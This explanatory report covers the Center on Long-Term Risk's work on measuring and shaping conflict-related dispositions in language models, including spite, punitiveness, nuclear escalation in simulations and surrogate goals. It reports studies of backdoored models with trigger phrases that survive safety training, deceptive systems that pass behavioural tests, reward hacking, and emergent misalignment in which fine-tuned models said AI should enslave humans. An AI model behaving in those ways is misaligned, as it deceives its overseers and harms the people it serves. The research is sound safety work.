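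Some of these properties are hard to test for because they closely resemble desirable ones. A test of punitiveness, for example, has to distinguish excessive punishment from ordinary deterrence. Preferences are even harder to test for. On Taylor's definition, a system prefers a result only if it chooses actions it believes will produce that result across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training, so one hostile answer is not enough to show spite. Taylor also was not sure that powerful AI systems would be best described as pursuing goals. If they are not, researchers might need other categories.

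Taylor planned to rely mostly on behavioural tests at first. Researchers could in principle look for these properties inside a model, by using probes to read its internal activity or by working out how its parts function, but Taylor thought such evaluations were still at a very early stage.

### How can anyone tell whether a test works?

Researchers cannot realistically stage the conflicts that CLR worries about, and Taylor thought they might never be able to. The agenda proposed four substitutes for a direct check:

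- Compare different tests of the same property.
- Where they disagree, find out which better predicts behaviour in new situations.
- Make small changes, such as rewording a question, and see whether the result survives.
- Search for cases in which the test gives the wrong verdict.

These checks can expose some bad tests, but others could pass. Two tests may agree because they share a flaw. For example, a model that has learned to give the conventionally fair answer to anything that looks like a moral dilemma will do well on both. A test can also predict behaviour in many small disputes but fail in a large one. Chan and colleagues cited an experiment by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez that found a similar gap in people, whose choices in economic games poorly predicted what they did outside the laboratory.

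Taylor also mentioned the deception that Macé and colleagues had considered. A deceptive system would pass every behavioural test it recognised, including tests in new situations. Training the system on the tests wouldn't solve this, since it might learn to pass them while keeping the dangerous disposition. Behavioural tests are therefore better at finding such a disposition than at ruling one out.

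### Measuring conflict behaviour in 2026

Researchers outside CLR have since run much larger tests, mostly of escalation and cooperation rather than spite. Newer models have already replaced the ones they used. But three groups tested the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which allows a rough version of Taylor's first check.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

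*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models for one recommendation at a time. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in at most 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

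The table below compares GPT-5.2's results and includes its results in two of the games that Cobben and colleagues used. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperation is risky for a player who isn't sure the other will cooperate.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, crises without a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 17% of games |
| Payne, crises with a deadline | Did so in every game |
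| Jensen and colleagues, escalation | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Cobben and colleagues, Chicken | Reached the best joint outcome in 91% of scenarios |
| Cobben and colleagues, stag hunt | Did so in 31% of scenarios |

The figures measure different things, because a game in Payne's simulation has many turns, and so many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Even so, someone who had seen only the crises without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 restrained and badly misjudged how it behaved in crises with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The simulation also had invented states and victory conditions, and every game produced a winner, so models that were simply trying to win might escalate in the same way.

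Answers also varied between runs and with small changes to the prompt. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reported a difference that is harder to defend, with some models recommending a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

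Results also depend on how much a scenario looks like a game. Across the 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested, two copies of the same model reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of all scenarios and 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemma scenarios. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. Promises could also make outcomes worse. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent when the players could exchange messages first, and to 38 per cent when they could sign a contract. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve.

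Cobben and colleagues also looked for signs that models had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34 per cent of the samples. But they searched the models' written reasoning, so they would have missed any suspicion that a model did not write down.

The recent measurement closest to CLR's own list is of punitiveness. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed people and four language models how one player had divided 30 points with another. They could then spend up to nine of their own ten points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. The models became much more willing to punish when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, but little more willing as it became more unequal, whereas people punished more as the unfairness grew. The number of points it took to punish also influenced the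 models less than it did people. Asking the models to rate their emotions first made them punish more, so the result depended partly on how the test was run.

This looks like the disproportionate punishment that worried Taylor, and it contrasts with the leniency that Chan and colleagues had seen in 2023. But the observer could only take everything or do nothing, so the models could not choose a milder penalty. The encounter was also anonymous and happened only once, so the observer had nothing to gain personally from deterring the divider. The models may have been acting on a preference for the divider to suffer a loss, or applying a rule that unfairness deserves punishment, and their choices alone cannot distinguish the two.

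## Could training put such dispositions in or take them out?

Taylor's agenda also called for experiments on training, because measuring a disposition does not explain where it comes from. In June 2024, CLR's researchers and their collaborators were working on three such projects. CLR lists results from only one, on surrogate goals.

### Teaching a model to be selfish or spiteful

Riché was fine-tuning models, which means training existing models further on a small set of chosen examples. He taught them a way of bargaining in one setting and then tested how they behaved in others. There were three experiments:

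- Train a model to act selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once, where a selfish player defects. Then test it where a selfish player may do better by cooperating. A model that has learned to pursue its own interests should switch to cooperation, while one that has merely learned to defect should not.
- Train a model to behave spitefully in simple scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, and look for spite elsewhere.
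- Train a model on examples in which it helps a spiteful user and acts spitefully on that user's behalf. Then look for spite when no such user is giving it instructions.

Riché also checked whether the training changed the models' answers to persona evaluations, which measure whether a model agrees with statements typical of a certain character. Taylor hoped the project would show how uncooperative behaviour could arise by accident. The third experiment comes closest to a realistic accident, because developers routinely train models to do what users ask.

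Stastny, working with the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez, studied whether developers could influence a model they had failed to align. He used models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that safety training without the trigger does not always remove the hidden behaviour. Stastny asked whether such training could at least change what the model does when the trigger appears. If so, developers might be able to make a misaligned model less harmful without knowing what sets it off. Macé and colleagues' plan for reducing spite depends on developers having roughly this kind of control.

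The Center on Long-Term Risk lists no results from either project on its research page, which now marks Taylor's agenda "Superseded".

### Giving a model a surrogate goal

The third project tried to add a disposition that would make conflict less harmful. Oesterheld had proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working at CLR, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reported the first experiment on them, which tested whether a language model could act as if it had a surrogate goal.

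Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers. But Bob could have told his agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100, but doing so no longer hurts Bob.

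This is a safe Pareto improvement because Alice loses nothing by the change, whereas she would lose something if Bob committed his agent never to give in. Bob could also pay Alice to leave him alone, but to set the price he would have to estimate how she would otherwise have treated him, which a surrogate goal doesn't require.

The surrogate goal requires Alice to believe that Bob's agent minds the burning as much as the advertisements. Even then, she has no reason to prefer one threat to the other and may keep threatening Bob with advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this might backfire if Alice ignored the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues left this adjustment out and tried to get the same response to both threats, which they thought was harder.

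The simplest method tested was a prompt containing an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money.

Another method split the work into three steps and gave each to the model in a separate conversation:

1. Decide whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, rewrite the scenario with the ordinary threat that it replaces. "I'll burn $100" becomes "I'll spend $100 on advertisements against you".
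3. Respond to the rewritten scenario, or to the original if the first step found no surrogate threat.

The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is a surrogate one, and so that nobody will come to harm. In the third step, the model receives only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it would have to that threat.

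The remaining method was fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. In one version, they collected the model's responses to ordinary threats, including its reasoning, and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. The model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about a different harm. The researchers had thought this mismatch might confuse it, but the method worked "surprisingly well". It worked better with GPT-3.5's own responses than with responses from GPT-4, a stronger model. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary threats, to keep its responses to those the same, and on pointless threats, to teach it to refuse them.

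### How well did the methods work?

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat (the company will spread damaging rumours), a surrogate threat (it will burn the same amount of its own money) and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

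The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in. In each scenario, *p* is the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *q* is the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main score is the average of (*q* − *p*)² across scenarios, and a perfect method scores zero. If the original model gives in to the ordinary threat 40 per cent of the time and the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat 50 per cent of the time, the squared difference for that scenario is 0.1², or 0.01. Two batches of 20 responses can differ by chance even when the underlying probabilities are equal, so the researchers corrected for this. Some of the corrected estimates were below zero, although the true value can't be negative.

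Fine-tuning scored best on this measure, the three-step method came close behind, and the simple prompt did far worse. The two better methods barely changed how models responded to ordinary threats and did not make them more likely to give in to pointless ones.

A surrogate goal could also do harm if the agent pursued it when nobody was making a threat. An agent that minds money being burned might waste Bob's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. The right-hand column below shows roughly how far each method shifted the probability that a model would act to save the money.

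| Method | Response to surrogate threats | Shift when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Best | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

The fine-tuned models in this comparison also received the simple prompt, so the training may not account for all 9 points. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4's scores.

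Oesterheld and colleagues preferred the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. Its near-tie with fine-tuning on the main score is hard to interpret because there was no fair comparison of the two on the same model. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable responses in just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step method leaves the model unchanged and puts the surrogate goal into the program that runs it. That may be enough for Bob, provided Alice trusts him to keep using the program. Only fine-tuning shows that training can give the model itself a new disposition, but it also affected behavior more than the three-step method did in situations where the disposition had no use.

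The researchers had to prepare the models before testing the methods. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, in which case any method would have passed. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones, which would have made it impossible to tell a surrogate goal from a general readiness to yield. The researchers rewrote the prompts to make the responses more varied and to discourage models from yielding to pointless threats. The results therefore show that the methods can work on models with suitable habits, which some of the models lacked at first.

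Real disputes would be harder than these scenarios, in which every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart and giving in to one plainly corresponded to giving in to the other. Bob's agent might be able to answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, for example, but it is unclear what the corresponding answer to burning money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party whom the surrogate threat wouldn't affect. The experiment tested only the target of the threats, so it doesn't show whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were all at least two years old when the paper came out in April 2026.

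### From measurement to personas

By then CLR had a new empirical agenda and new people in charge of it. In their plans for 2025, Taylor and Cook wanted CLR to become known as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks, and to work more closely with AI companies. They were considering three subjects: the personas that models develop, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and AI assistants for strategy research. CLR chose personas, although the second subject was closest to its earlier work on conflict.

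Cook became managing director in January 2025 and Taylor became research director. In July, Taylor (2025) announced in *Summer Update 2025* that she would leave at the end of August, largely because her ethical views differed from CLR's. Cook remained managing director, and Niels Warncke, a summer fellow in 2024, took over the empirical work. Clifton and Taylor are now on the board of trustees, according to CLR's *Team* page.

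Taylor described the persona work as building on the 2024 agenda, but its emphasis was different. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk explained that it was now less interested in evaluating dangerous properties than in understanding and steering how they emerge. It had also begun to consider AI systems that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict.

A persona, in this sense, is a collection of traits that tend to occur together. Models learn these associations from the text they train on. Training that strengthens one trait may then bring out others that were absent from the examples, which is one explanation of how spite learned in a simple game could spread to other situations.

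The best-known evidence for such spreading comes from a study that Warncke helped to lead. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended a paper the group had first published in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code in as many as half of cases, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the models were learning something about the motive behind the code as well as how to write it.

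Riché had asked in 2024 whether a bad disposition learned in one setting would appear in others, and this result shows that it can. It doesn't show that spite spreads in the same way, or that spreading is inevitable. In *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its outputs, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of harmless cheating, and the model then encouraged users to poison their husbands. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. That model sometimes found new ways to cheat but did not become more broadly misaligned.

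CLR's researchers also looked for ways to stop unwanted traits from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction for testing. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when tested. Tan and colleagues suggested that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training makes less of a general change to the model. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

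Inoculation prompting keeps a model from acquiring an unwanted trait in general use, but not always completely. Dymkiewicz, Riché and others later found that prompts resembling the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the method weakened the wanted one. They reduced both problems by training the model on clearly safe examples with different prompts. The method depends on developers knowing which trait they want to keep out and being able to describe it in an instruction.

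Most of CLR's empirical publications in the first half of 2026 were about this kind of selective learning. CLR reported in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it had decided to focus on malevolent personas and that a revised agenda would follow.

### Does competition make a model spiteful?

Macé and colleagues suggested in 2023 that zero-sum games might teach AI systems to be spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since tested a version of this idea by investigating whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spite in other situations, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute helped fund the work. CLR had not published it by December 2025, and its research page still lists no paper on it.

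In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. A model that maximizes its own score will therefore make the same choices and earn the same rewards as one that minimizes its opponent's, and training on the game cannot favor either. Their choices can differ in other games. In an invented example, a model must choose between 6 points for each player, and 5 points for itself with 1 for the other player. A selfish model takes the first option. If a model instead subtracts a quarter of the other player's points from its own, the first option is worth 4.5 and the second 4.75, so it gives up a point to reduce the other player's score.

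An independent study from 2025, *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, addresses a closely related question. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it the dictator game, a test of how it weighed its own payoff against someone else's, and a questionnaire on narcissism. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before the training.

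This is better evidence about competitive training than emergent misalignment is, because the model learned from its score in a game rather than from examples of bad behaviour. But selfishness is different from spite, and the prisoner's dilemma is not a constant-sum game, since both players can gain by cooperating.

Other kinds of training can make models more cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained together using Advantage Alignment earned higher collective payoffs across a wide range of social dilemmas, and that greedy opponents failed to exploit them. Taylor had wanted to know whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. High payoffs can't answer that question, because a model whose threats work never has to carry them out.
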